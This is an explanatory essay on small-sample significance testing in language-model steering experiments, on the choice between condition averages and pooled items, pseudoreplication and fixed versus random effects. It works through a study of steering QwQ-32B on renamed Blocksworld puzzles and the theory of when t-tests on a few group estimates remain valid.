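# Treating each experimental condition as one observation: small-sample tests of model interventions and their alternatives

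## Interventions, conditions, items and the one-sample t-test

Researchers who study language models often make a deliberate change to a model or its processing, called an intervention, and measure whether the model performs better than an unchanged baseline. They usually test the intervention on several versions of a task, since a gain on one version could be a quirk of that version. This gives them a short list of average improvements, one per version, and they often use a one-sample t-test to decide whether those improvements could be due to chance. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies the test to a planning puzzle with 14 different vocabularies.

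Their intervention was a form of steering. A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer represents every fragment of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To steer the model, a researcher picks a layer and adds a vector (a list of numbers of the same length) to its activations, or mixes the two. The model then computes the remaining layers from the altered activations.

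A hypothetical experiment illustrates the remaining terms. A team has a vector that it expects to help a model with block-stacking puzzles, and it mixes the vector in at layer 20. The team has rewritten the puzzles in five odd vocabularies, so that "pick up" might become "simmer". Each vocabulary is a condition, meaning one named version of the task that yields one average improvement. Each puzzle is an item, and every condition has its own 100 puzzles. Each attempt at a puzzle is a run, and the model gets one run per puzzle without steering and one with it.

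| Condition | Correct at baseline | Correct with steering | Newly solved | Newly failed | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking words | 30 | 39 | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Sailing words | 42 | 43 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Weather words | 25 | 31 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Colour words | 18 | 22 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Nonsense syllables | 35 | 35 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

### Working the test

The t-test uses only the differences in the last column. The baselines range from 18 to 42 because some vocabularies are much harder for the model than others, and subtracting them removes that variation from the comparison. The standard error of the mean difference is 1.6 points. It would have been 5.5 if the team had treated the five baseline scores and the five steered scores as two unrelated groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise recommends subtracting scores question by question when comparing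 two models on the same questions, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

The calculation goes as follows.

- The mean improvement is (9 + 1 + 6 + 4 + 0) / 5 = 4.0 points.
- The deviations from that mean are 5, −3, 2, 0 and −4. Their squares add up to 54. Dividing by one less than the number of conditions gives a variance of 13.5, and its square root is the standard deviation, 3.67 points.
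- The standard error, which estimates how far the mean would wander if the team repeated the study with five fresh conditions, is 3.67 / √5 = 1.64 points.
- The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error: 4.0 / 1.64 = 2.43.

In symbols, with d̄ for the mean improvement, s for the standard deviation and n for the number of conditions:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

The team needs a reference distribution to turn 2.43 into a probability. The normal curve would do for thousands of observations, but with only five, the standard deviation s is an imprecise estimate, and t can easily reach 2.43 because s happened to be small. The t distribution allows for this with fatter tails, and how fat they are depends on the degrees of freedom. Here there are n − 1 = 4, because the five deviations from the mean must sum to zero and so only four can vary freely.

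The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true mean improvement were zero and the test's assumptions held. A one-tailed test counts only large positive values as extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.036. A two-tailed test also counts large negative values, which doubles the p-value to 0.072. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the same five numbers are significant only in the one-tailed test. A one-tailed test is legitimate if the team committed to the direction before seeing the data and would have treated a large drop in accuracy as no finding. A team that picks the favourable tail after seeing the data has a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 5%.

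A confidence interval gives more information than either p-value. The two-tailed 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.776 standard errors, where 2.776 is the cut-off for four degrees of freedom. This interval runs from −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a gain twice as large as the observed one. Miller uses the more familiar multiplier 1.96, which suits evaluations with many questions. With five condition averages, it would give an interval of 0.8 to 7.2, and such intervals would contain the true value only 88% of the time, even if the data were normal.

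A test's false-positive rate is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when the true mean improvement is zero, and this rate should be 5% for a test run at the 5% level. Its power is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when there is a real effect of a given size. If the true mean improvement were 4 points and the true standard deviation across conditions were 3.67, a study with five conditions would reach significance about 64% of the time with a one-tailed test and 46% with a two-tailed test. A non-significant result from so few conditions is therefore weak evidence that steering has no effect.

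### Why five observations and not five hundred

An alternative to reducing the model's 500 puzzle attempts to five numbers is to score each puzzle +1 if the model solved it only with steering, −1 if it solved it only without steering, and 0 otherwise, then run the t-test on all 500 scores. The mean is still 4 points, but the standard error falls to 1.25, t rises to 3.19, and the two-tailed p-value drops from 0.072 to 0.0015.

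Pooling repeated runs can inflate t further. Suppose the team runs every puzzle four times with the model set to always choose its most probable next word, and it gives the same answer each time. The repeats add no information, but the team now has 2,000 scores and a t of 6.4. The condition averages don't change, so their t stays at 2.43.

These analyses differ in their unit of analysis, the thing that counts as one independent observation. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term pseudoreplication for using the wrong unit, and so testing for an effect with a measure of error that does not fit the hypothesis. Ecologists were taking many samples from one pond or plot and counting each sample as a separate trial of the treatment. Of the surveyed field experiments that used significance tests, 48% made some version of this mistake.

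One of his examples assumes a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. An experimenter splits a field in two, sprays one half, and compares beetle counts. The halves differ slightly anyway, with 52 beetles per square metre in one and 50 in the other. With 3 samples from each half, a t-test at the 5% level gives a significant result 6% of the time. This rises to 16% with 30 samples and 88% with 300, because more samples make it easier to detect the real difference between the halves, which the herbicide did not cause. If the experimenter instead randomly assigns many small plots to be sprayed or left alone, the false-positive rate stays at 5% regardless of the number of plots.

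Unlike the beetle field, the steering experiment has a baseline for every condition, which helps, but pooling fails in the same way. The condition averages in the table have an observed variance of 13.5 (in squared points). About 7.8 of this comes from chance in which puzzles the team used. The remaining 5.7 or so estimates how much the true effect of steering varies between vocabularies. The pooled standard error includes only the 7.8. If steering had no effect on average across vocabularies but helped some and hurt others to this extent, the pooled test would give a significant result about 14% of the time. With 1,000 puzzles per condition, it would do so about half the time.

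Hurlbert calls pooling data from genuine replicates "sacrificial pseudoreplication", because it discards the information on how much the replicates vary. In his made-up example, two plots are fenced against foxes and two are left open, and male and female voles are counted in each. Pooling all 303 animals gives a significant difference in sex ratio (p < 0.05), but nearly all of the difference comes from one plot that has an unusual ratio and most of the animals. A t-test on the four plot percentages gives p ≈ 0.47.

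His remedy, which the steering team also used, is to average within each unit and then test the averages. Extra items still help because they make each condition average more precise, which shrinks the 7.8, but they add no degrees of freedom and do not change the 5.7. Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, objected that the idea of pseudoreplication had become an influential doctrine for judging papers despite receiving very little critical analysis. The narrower point about variance does not depend on that doctrine, and it applies wherever data come in groups. Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

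No unit is right for every study. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites both Hurlbert and Miller in support of analysing results by item, treating each short scenario, rather than each response to it, as one observation. This accounts for repeated runs of the same scenario. A claim that steering works across vocabularies needs a coarser unit, because the vocabulary has to vary.

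### Fixed and random effects

The pooled p-value of 0.0015 is calculated correctly. Each condition had its own puzzles, so the 500 scores are independent draws, and they support the conclusion that steering helps with puzzles of this sort in these five vocabularies, taken together. The t-test on the five averages tests whether steering helps across vocabularies in general. The appropriate test depends on whether the team regards the conditions as fixed or random.

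A factor is fixed when its levels are the only ones of interest, and random when they stand for a wider population that the claim is about. If a company's product will only ever use five particular vocabularies, vocabulary is a fixed factor and the variation between vocabularies adds no uncertainty to their average. If the five are meant to represent all the ways someone might rename a puzzle, vocabulary is random, and the result for a sixth might be quite different.

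Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, collects five conflicting definitions of fixed and random effects, so a factor can be fixed under one and random under another. He points out that under the definition used here, which is one of the five, an effect can change from fixed to random when the researcher's goal changes, even though the data and design stay the same. Gelman would rather drop both terms and describe effects as constant or varying across groups. For a t-test on condition averages, however, this dependence on the researcher's goal is useful because it ties the choice of analysis to the claim the researcher wants to make.

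Coleman raised the worry about mixing the two up in 1964, in the study of language, and Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, explain it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Almost any researcher would prefer the second title, but an analysis that ignores variation from word to word supports only the first.

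A large sample in one respect does not make up for a small one in another. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, raised this problem about an experiment that sent emails to more than 250,000 people but used only ten sender names, each associated with a Black or a White identity. Ten names is a small sample for drawing conclusions about names of each kind.

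Language models call for particular care because changes that look trivial to a person can greatly affect a model's answers. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4, then a leading model, how often a word appeared in a list of 20. It was right 48% of the time with one phrasing of the question and 76% with another that any reader would take as equivalent. Each figure came from 500 trials, enough for a conventional margin of error of about 4 points. That margin accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of phrasing, which moved the result by 28 points. Newer models count better, but for any model, testing thousands of items under one condition cannot show how much results differ between conditions.

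So the team that wants to draw conclusions about vocabularies in general has good reason to test five averages. Whether it should trust the p-value depends on four further questions.

- **Are the condition averages independent?** Here every vocabulary had its own puzzles. Researchers often put the same puzzles through every condition, in what statisticians call a crossed design, and then a few puzzles that respond unusually well to steering can raise all the averages at once.
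- **Are they close enough to normal?** The t distribution is exact for independent draws from one normal distribution. Five or fourteen numbers are too few to check that shape with any confidence.
- **What population is the claim about?** Someone made up these vocabularies. Nobody drew them at random from a list of all possible ones, so "vocabularies in general" needs some defence.
- **How many tests did the team run?** If it tried the vector at eight layers and reported layer 20 because layer 20 came out best, it gave itself eight chances at a false positive, and the 0.036 takes account of one.

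## A published case: 14 renamed planning tasks tested as 14 observations

The hypothetical five-vocabulary experiment follows the outline of the real steering study by Kharlapenko and colleagues. They studied QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers). They hypothesized that when a puzzle uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways, the model gradually builds a new internal meaning for each word as it works, and that these meanings help it find the solution. If so, giving the model its late-stage meanings early on should help it solve more puzzles.

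### Fifteen vocabularies for one puzzle

The puzzle is Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand rearranges blocks one at a time. It has four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack) and a few facts to track, such as which block sits on which. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames the actions and facts. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block "craves" the block beneath it. The prompt spells out what each action requires and changes, so a solver doesn't need the words' everyday meanings. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the same puzzles in the Mystery vocabulary.

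The team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write 14 more vocabularies, making 15 in all. Each vocabulary, which they call a naming, is one condition. They translated the same 300 four-block puzzles into every naming.

Without steering, QwQ solved only 5% of puzzles in a gardening vocabulary (plant, harvest, nurture, prune) and 14% in a legal one, but 48% when the actions were called whisper, banish, entangle and unmask. The researchers' explanation is that words that already belong together are harder to detach from their usual meanings.

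Naming 3 used random strings such as "tltezi", and the model solved 65% of its puzzles with about 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) of working, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other namings. In its working, it recognised the task as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. The team concluded that some version of the puzzle was probably in the training data, and excluded naming 3 because the model was skipping the process they wanted to study. The exclusion was reasonable because it was based on the model's working, not on how well steering did, but it limits the claim to vocabularies in which the model doesn't recognise the puzzle. Nonsense words don't always lead to recognition. Accuracy was 29% on a later naming with invented words like "flixate", and the researchers did not report the model recognising it.

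### From late working to early working

The team built the vectors from 40 puzzles that the model had solved, out of a pool of 200, and measured the effect of steering on the remaining 100. Those 100 puzzles were the same in all 14 namings, so the design is crossed.

Building and applying a vector took four steps.

1. Around the 7,000th token of the model's working, find the places where it mentions a given action, such as "attack", and average its activations there.
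2. Subtract the average over all the actions. What remains is whatever distinguishes this action from the others.
3. Take a held-out puzzle and the first 2,500 tokens of the model's own unsteered attempt at it. Wherever the action appears between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, mix the vector into the activations at one chosen layer.
4. Let the model carry on from there, and check whether its final plan works.

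They did the same for the words that describe the state of the blocks. The mixing rule was

h′ = s·h + (1 − s)·v

where h is the original activation, v is the vector and s is the mixing scale. With s = 2/3, the result is two parts original to one part vector. The team then rescaled h′ to the length of h, so that steering changed the direction of the activations and left their overall size alone.

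They compared three kinds of vector. An in-naming vector comes from the vocabulary it steers. A cross-naming vector is the average of the in-naming vectors for one action across all the vocabularies. Averaging should cancel what is specific to words like "attack" or "plant" and keep what they share, which is the action of picking up a block. A random vector has the same length as an in-naming vector but no meaning.

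The model used greedy decoding, which means it always chose its most probable next token, and it made one steered attempt at each puzzle per setting. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but the software running the model introduced small numerical errors over long stretches of text. The researchers cite these errors as one reason for testing many namings.

The researchers picked the mixing scale by trying several values at layer 20 with in-naming vectors. Scales of 2/3 and 4/5 did about equally well. The average gain was slightly higher at 4/5, but they chose 2/3 because its effect was more stable across namings. Choosing for stability is sensible, but it also tends to raise t, because disagreement between namings lowers t. The researchers don't describe using a separate set of puzzles to choose the scale, so the layer 20 results are somewhat less independent of that choice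 than the results at other layers.

### Nine tests

The statistical appendix has nine one-sample t-tests, each on 14 average improvements. The first four columns of numbers below are published, and the last three are calculated from them with 13 degrees of freedom. All improvements are in percentage points.

| Layer and vector | Mean | Standard error | t | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p | 95% interval | SD between namings |
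|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, in-naming | 1.57 | 0.84 | 1.878 | 0.042 | 0.083 | −0.24 to 3.38 | 3.1 |
| 20, cross-naming | 1.79 | 0.97 | 1.846 | 0.044 | 0.088 | −0.31 to 3.89 | 3.6 |
| 20, random | −0.36 | 1.08 | −0.332 | 0.627 | 0.75 | −2.69 to 1.97 | 4.0 |
| 30, in-naming | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.63 | −2.15 to 3.43 | 4.8 |
| 30, cross-naming | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.133 | 0.139 | 0.28 | −1.23 to 3.95 | 4.5 |
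| 40, in-naming | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.618 | 0.274 | 0.55 | −1.42 to 2.56 | 3.4 |
| 40, cross-naming | 1.43 | 0.64 | 2.249 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.05 to 2.81 | 2.4 |
| 50, in-naming | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.352 | 0.365 | 0.73 | −1.82 to 2.54 | 3.8 |
| 50, cross-naming | 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.531 | 0.075 | 0.15 | −0.39 to 2.25 | 2.3 |

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that steering with refined vectors improves accuracy, most clearly at layers 20 and 40. They cite the three one-tailed p-values below 0.05, the lack of any gain from random vectors, and the better results from cross-naming vectors than from in-naming ones at every layer in the table. They call the effects moderate and the findings as a whole preliminary.

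All eight rows for refined vectors have positive means, but they are much weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because every row uses the same puzzles and subtracts the same baseline scores. If the baseline run happened to go badly, all eight improvements would rise together.

### Recalculating the single tests

With two-tailed tests, the p-values at layer 20 rise above 0.05 for both kinds of vector, and only cross-naming steering at layer 40 stays below it. The team justified one-tailed tests by saying they expected improvements, which their theory does predict, but they probably would have treated a large drop from refined vectors as a finding too. Elsewhere in the paper they interpret a dip in the in-naming results before layer 20, and they take the harm done by mismatched vectors in the middle layers as a sign of how the model works. The two-tailed values are therefore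 safer to quote.

The intervals show the size of the effect better. At layer 20, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly four points. At layer 40, the cross-naming interval starts at 0.05 points, just above zero. Each interval is for a single test and is not adjusted for the fact that nine tests were run or that all the namings share the same puzzles.

The published percentages can also be converted back into puzzle counts. Each mean multiplied by 14 gives a whole number, to within rounding, as expected if every naming had exactly 100 test puzzles. On that basis, cross-naming steering at layer 40 produced a net gain of 20 solved puzzles out of 1,400 attempts. At layer 20, in-naming vectors produced a net gain of 22 puzzles, cross-naming vectors a net gain of 25, and random vectors a net loss of 5.

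Since the changes are whole numbers, the mean and t together determine the sum of the squared changes, which is enough to check how fragile a result is. At layer 40, the 14 cross-naming changes add up to 20 and their squares add up to 102. The average change is 1.43, so at least one naming gained at most one puzzle. If steering had solved one puzzle fewer in that naming, the two-tailed p-value would have been above 0.05. The same change would also push the one-tailed p-value for cross-naming vectors at layer 20 above 0.05. Given the numerical errors in long runs, repeating the experiment could change the count by that much.

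A p-value of 0.055 is nearly the same evidence about whether steering works as one of 0.042. Someone who found the result mildly encouraging before should still find it so, and the label "significant" adds little in this case.

### How much the namings differ

The last column of the table is the standard deviation of the 14 improvements, which is the published standard error multiplied by √14. It ranges from 2.3 to 4.8 points and is larger than the mean improvement in every row. For example, with cross-naming vectors at layer 20, a naming one standard deviation below average would have lost nearly two points.

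The random vectors carry no information about the puzzle, yet the improvements they produced had a standard deviation of 4.0, larger than that of six of the eight refined settings. Disturbing the model early in a long chain of working seems to be enough to make it solve some puzzles it would have failed and fail some it would have solved. The researchers lean towards the view that steering suits some vocabularies and hurts others, and suggest that some meanings are easier to refine than others. They may be right, but disturbance alone could also explain these results.

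A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If 100 independent puzzles each have a small chance of changing from failed to solved or back, the variance of the net change, in squared points, is about equal to the number that change. The variance for cross-naming vectors at layer 40 is 5.6, so if about six puzzles in each naming changed in either direction, chance alone would account for all the differences between namings. The published table has only net changes, so readers can't use it to tell whether the differences come from chance or from the vocabularies.

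This ambiguity matters little for the t-test, because the standard deviation includes both kinds of variation. It does affect the choice of follow-up experiment, because testing more puzzles per naming would reduce only the variation that comes from individual puzzles, and reducing the effect of the rest would require more namings. The team wrote five extra namings and published their baseline accuracies, but no steering results for them.

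### What the comparison vectors leave open

Each t-test compares steering with no steering, but the hypothesis is that the refined vectors help because of the meanings they carry. Testing this requires comparing them with vectors that disturb the model equally but carry the wrong meaning or none.

The random vectors at layer 20 produced a mean change of −0.36 points (p = 0.627), which the researchers take to confirm that the gains from refined vectors are not a by-product of disturbance. But the interval for the random vectors, −2.69 to 1.97, includes the refined vectors' gains of 1.57 and 1.79. Finding that one result is significant and another is not does not test whether the two differ.

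The right test would subtract the random result from the refined result within each naming and run a t-test on the 14 differences. For in-naming vectors, the mean difference is 1.93 points. Its standard error depends on the correlation between the two sets of improvements across namings, which the table doesn't report. If the correlation were zero, t would be about 1.4, which isn't significant even in a one-tailed test. If it were above about 0.38, the difference would be significant in a one-tailed test. Some positive correlation is likely because both sets subtract the same baseline, but determining whether it is high enough requires the scores for each naming.

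The team also tried a more demanding control, in which they shuffled the in-naming vectors among the words. The vector for "pick up" might go to "stack", and the vector for "stack" to "put down". The shuffled vectors have realistic contents but are attached to the wrong words. If the benefit comes from correct meanings, shuffling should remove it.

Shuffled vectors did lower accuracy in the middle layers, from about 5 to 20, but from layer 30 onwards they raised it by about as much as the correctly matched vectors. The researchers suggest that all the action vectors share some useful structure, so even a mismatched one can occasionally help. They call the experiment exploratory because it covered fewer layers and namings and the late-layer effects were uneven, and they list the late gains among the paper's limitations.

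That caveat deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests, because the only result that stays significant in a two-tailed test comes from layer 40. The caveat doesn't refute that result, which used cross-naming vectors, whereas the shuffling experiment used in-naming vectors. But a gain at layer 40 supports the theory less than it would if shuffled vectors had failed there. Changing the unit of analysis can't fix this, because even a valid t-test against the baseline wouldn't show why accuracy rose.

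Two other experiments in the paper make the sharper comparison, between matched and shuffled vectors. In one, the team replaced the activations for action words with cross-naming vectors, and the model did better when the vectors matched the words than when they were shuffled. In the other, they subtracted the refined vectors during the model's working. In the better of two layer ranges, this cut accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled vectors did, with a reported uncertainty of ±1.06. These results add to the evidence from the nine t-tests that the refined meanings matter.

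### What other steering papers count

Other researchers who steer models have made quite different choices about what counts as one observation.

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked five small models to name as many animals as they could. Both people and language models tend to list several related animals, such as sea creatures, before switching to another group. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that controls how often the model switches. They generated 100 lists for each model and layer, giving each list its own random seed (the number that fixes the model's random word choices). In their appendix, they give a general rule that each seed contributes one observation to every test.

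For the steering test, Leckie and colleagues instead pooled every switch and non-switch across all the seeds and applied Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions on the assumption that each count is independent. Gemma-2-9B, one of the models, names about 36 animals per list, so 100 ordinary lists contain roughly 3,500 steps from one animal to the next. Those steps are hardly independent, because a model that has just started on farm animals has several more to name before it runs out.

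The choice makes no difference to the headline result. Steering at layer 26 raised Gemma-2-9B's switch rate from 29% to 70%. Because rates must lie between 0 and 1, the variation between lists is limited, and even in the worst case the gap would be nearly six standard errors with one observation per list. The choice could matter for weaker effects, such as those from attempts to make Llama-3.1-8B switch less often.

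All 100 lists answer the same request about animals, so they show how steering affects responses to that request across random seeds, but not how much the effect would change for a list of tools or cities. In this respect, 100 seeds are less informative than 14 namings.

Researchers more commonly use the individual test question as the unit. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) steered models that handle both images and text by strengthening or weakening a small set of neurons. They assessed the gains with a paired bootstrap, drawing random samples of test questions with replacement 1,000 times and counting how often the gain fell below zero. Each draw kept the steered and unsteered scores for a question together. They tested each of their four tasks separately, and the conclusion applies to new questions of the same kind.

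Their numbers aren't quite consistent, though. In answering questions about images, their method beat a simpler form of steering by 1.25 points on average, and the resampled gains had a standard deviation of 0.96. If those gains were normally distributed, about a tenth would fall below zero, for a two-sided p-value near 0.19, but the paper reports p < 0.001. This may be partly because each resample had only 500 questions when the test set had 3,000, which makes the spread about 2.4 times too wide. Correcting for this lowers the p-value to about 0.001, so the gain is probably real.

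*CoSteer* (2026) also treats each evaluation sample as one observation, in a paired t-test. Its method is a borderline case of steering because it changes a large model's scores for possible next words but leaves its activations alone. A small model on the user's device supplies the adjustment, based on private information that the large model never sees. The tests of whether the output suits a user's preferences used 200 samples from each of four datasets.

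With 800 paired samples, a very small gain can be statistically significant, and one of the starred results is an increase in a creativity score from 0.7597 to 0.7619. This result may also be inconsistent with the table's standard deviations, which are 0.15 without the method and 0.06 with it. If these describe the spread across samples, the differences between paired scores must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.09, so t would be below 1, too low for significance. By contrast, the t statistics in the 14-naming study all agree with their means and standard errors.

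Some studies with a handful of natural conditions could be analysed in the same way as the 14 namings. In *SteerVLM*, Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that steers an image-and-text model towards one attitude and away from its opposite, for example towards finding bright colours energising instead of overwhelming. They tested five such pairs with 20 held-out samples each, and a second model scored the responses from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.71, and the best alternative averaged 0.57.

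The published averages for the five pairs allow a t-test with one observation per pair. The advantages over that alternative are 0.29, 0.04, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.06, which gives t = 2.86 with four degrees of freedom and a two-tailed p-value of about 0.046. This is some evidence that the advantage extends to other attitudes, though two of the five pairs account for most of the advantage.

### How common is the practice?

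A published case shows that some researchers run t-tests on condition averages, but not how many do. Of the four papers above whose significance tests are described here, one used condition averages. Those four weren't a random sample of steering papers, and even if they had been, a 95% interval for the true share would run from below 1% to about 81%.

The closest thing to a broad survey covers benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or used benchmarks for language models and found that 16% used statistical tests. This suggests a more basic problem than the choice of unit, since most of the papers ran no test at all. But benchmark papers and steering papers have different aims and habits, and the 16% figure does not separate tests on questions from tests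 on condition averages.

A proper estimate would require taking a random sample of steering papers and checking the unit behind each test, including those in the appendices. Someone who read only the general rule in the paper by Leckie and colleagues would record the paper's unit as the seed, which is wrong for the steering result.

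## When a t-test on condition averages is mathematically valid

The mathematical support for running a t-test on condition averages comes mostly from economics, where researchers often have thousands of records but only a few groups, such as regions or years, that they can treat as independent. For such data, Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic Based Correlation and Heterogeneity Robust Inference*, recommend splitting the records into q groups, estimating the effect separately in each, and running an ordinary t-test on the q estimates, with q − 1 degrees of freedom.

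Finance researchers were already using a similar method. Following work by Fama and MacBeth in 1973, they fit a separate regression to each year of stock-market data and ran a t-test on the yearly coefficients. Ibragimov and Müller knew of no formal justification for this method and provided one. The 14-naming study has the same structure, with q = 14 and each naming's average improvement as one estimate.

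The justification requires the estimates to be independent, close to normal, and centred on the same true effect. It doesn't require them to be equally precise, which is useful here because the estimates for different namings probably aren't. Without steering, the model solved only 5% of puzzles in the gardening vocabulary. Steering can therefore turn few solved puzzles into failures, so the net change may vary less there than in a vocabulary with a baseline of 48%.

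The results below all assume independence, which is the requirement most clearly in doubt for the 14 namings because they share test puzzles. In more recent work in this line, *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, Lau and Li (2025) also assume independence between groups but allow any dependence within a group.

### Why unequal variances do little harm

The textbook t-test assumes that all observations have the same variance. Bakirov and Székely (2006) showed in *Student's t-test for Gaussian scale mixtures* that, for independent normal observations with a common mean and any variances, a two-tailed t-test rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than its nominal level (it is conservative). This holds for two or more observations at any level up to 2Φ(−√3), or about 8.3%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the 10% level it holds for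 up to 14 observations.

A few very noisy conditions don't produce extra false positives, because a large gain in one condition raises the standard deviation as well as the mean. As an extreme example, suppose steering raises accuracy by 40 points in one naming and changes nothing in the other 13. The two effects cancel, so t is exactly 1 and the one-tailed p-value is 0.17. Both values would be the same if the gain were 4 points or 90.

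The algebra behind this is short. For n improvements, let

R = (sum of the improvements)² / (sum of their squares)

Then

t² = (n − 1)R / (n − R)

t² increases with R, so t passes its cut-off exactly when R passes a corresponding threshold. A condition with zero improvement adds nothing to either sum in R, so R is 1 if only one condition changes and at most 2 if two change.

Bakirov and Székely then looked for the combination of variances that makes a false positive most likely. They proved that in the worst case, some number k of the observations always have equal variance and the rest have zero variance, so only n cases need to be compared. For 14 conditions and a two-tailed test at the 10% level, where the cut-off is 1.771 and R has to exceed 2.72, the false positive rates are as follows.

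| Conditions that vary, out of 14 | False-positive rate of a two-tailed 10% test |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 8.6% |
| 8 | 9.9% |
| 14 | 10% |

The test's false-positive rate is highest when all the variances are equal, as the textbook t-test assumes. Unequal variances can lower it considerably when there are few groups. Ibragimov and Müller calculated the rate for a 5% test under two patterns of unequal variance. With four groups it could fall far below 5%, but with 16 it never dropped much below 4%.

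### One-tailed tests and the limit of 14

The steering team used one-tailed tests at the 5% level, but the theorem concerns two-tailed tests. If the true mean improvement is zero and each condition average is normally distributed, a set of improvements is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs turns t into −t, so large positive and large negative values of t are equally likely. A one-tailed test therefore gives half as many false positives as a two-tailed test with the same cut-off.

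A one-tailed test at 5% has the same cut-off as a two-tailed test at 10%. The two-tailed test's false-positive rate stays at or below 10% for up to 14 conditions, so the one-tailed rate stays at or below 5%. The steering study has 14 namings, which is exactly the maximum.

With 15 or more conditions, the guarantee fails slightly at this level. The worst case is then 14 conditions that vary equally and others that never change. Bakirov and Székely tabulated the cut-offs that would restore the guarantee. The one-tailed 5% cut-off rises from 1.708 to 1.709 for 26 conditions, and from 1.645 to 1.650 in the limit of very many conditions. A researcher who keeps the ordinary cut-off has a false-positive rate of at most about 5.05%. The failure would have made no practical difference if the steering team had kept the naming it excluded and tested 15.

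The limit exists because 5% is slightly above the one-tailed threshold of about 4.2%, which is half of 8.3%. One-tailed tests at or below that threshold are safe for any number of conditions. At 2.5%, all the tabulated cut-offs match the ordinary ones.

*Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (Ibragimov, Kattuman and Skrobotov, 2021) gives the threshold for this result as 0.83, a misprint for 0.083. The larger value can't be right, because a t-test at the 83% level on 14 observations has a cut-off of about 0.2. When only one observation varies, t is always 1 or −1, so the test would reject a true null hypothesis every time.

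### What the guarantee costs

Reducing thousands of puzzle attempts to a few averages loses some power. Ibragimov and Müller compared their method with a test that uses the true variance of the overall estimate, which is unknown in practice. With equal variances and a 5% two-tailed test, the t-test's power was at most 32 percentage points lower with 4 groups, 13 points lower with 8 and 5.8 points lower with 16, so the loss with 14 conditions is modest. They also proved that, among tests that keep the guarantee for all variances and don't depend on the units of measurement, the t-test is the most powerful when the variances are equal.

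The test can also miss an intervention that works in only some conditions. Suppose steering adds the same amount in 3 of the 14 vocabularies and does nothing in the other 11. As the team tests more puzzles per vocabulary, the measured improvements approach these true values, and t approaches 1.88. That is above the one-tailed 5% cut-off of 1.771 but below the two-tailed cut-off of 2.160, so no number of extra puzzles would make the two-tailed result reliably significant. With four responsive vocabularies, t approaches 2.28, which exceeds both cut-offs. This is a drawback if the aim is to show that steering can ever help, but it is reasonable for a claim about vocabularies in general, because three successes in 14 leave a lot of doubt about the average.

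### Where normality comes from

Condition averages differ partly because of chance in the choice of puzzles and partly because steering's true effect is larger in some vocabularies. If the puzzles are independent, averaging over 100 of them makes the chance part close to normal, by the central limit theorem. Ibragimov and Müller justify normality this way in settings where every group has the same true effect.

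To apply the theorem to vocabularies in general, a researcher must also assume that the true effects vary suitably across vocabularies, because averaging does not make those effects normal. A researcher who draws conclusions only about the vocabularies tested does not need this assumption, but real differences between them still inflate the standard deviation and make the test more conservative than necessary.

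The "suitable" distributions include any Gaussian scale mixture, which you get by picking a variance at random and then drawing from a normal distribution with that variance. Suppose steering barely affects most vocabularies but has large effects on a few, and those effects are as likely to help as to hurt. The improvements would then have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the theorem would still apply. Logistic, double exponential and t distributions are all Gaussian scale mixtures, including t distributions with tails so heavy that they have no variance.

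Symmetric errors alone do not make the t-test valid. Székely (2006), in *Student's t-test for scale mixture errors*, studied the worst case when the only assumption is that each error is as likely to be positive as negative. In one bad case, steering changes exactly three of the 14 namings, each by the same amount and each up or down with equal probability, and leaves the others unchanged. All three go up with probability 1/8, and t is then 1.88, which exceeds the one-tailed 5% cut-off, so the test has a false-positive rate of 12.5%. Székely's calculations suggest that in large samples the cut-off would have to rise from 1.645 to about 2 to keep the false-positive rate within 5% in every such case. Symmetry is enough for sign-flip tests, which get their reference distribution by reversing the signs of the observed improvements.

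### Skewed effects

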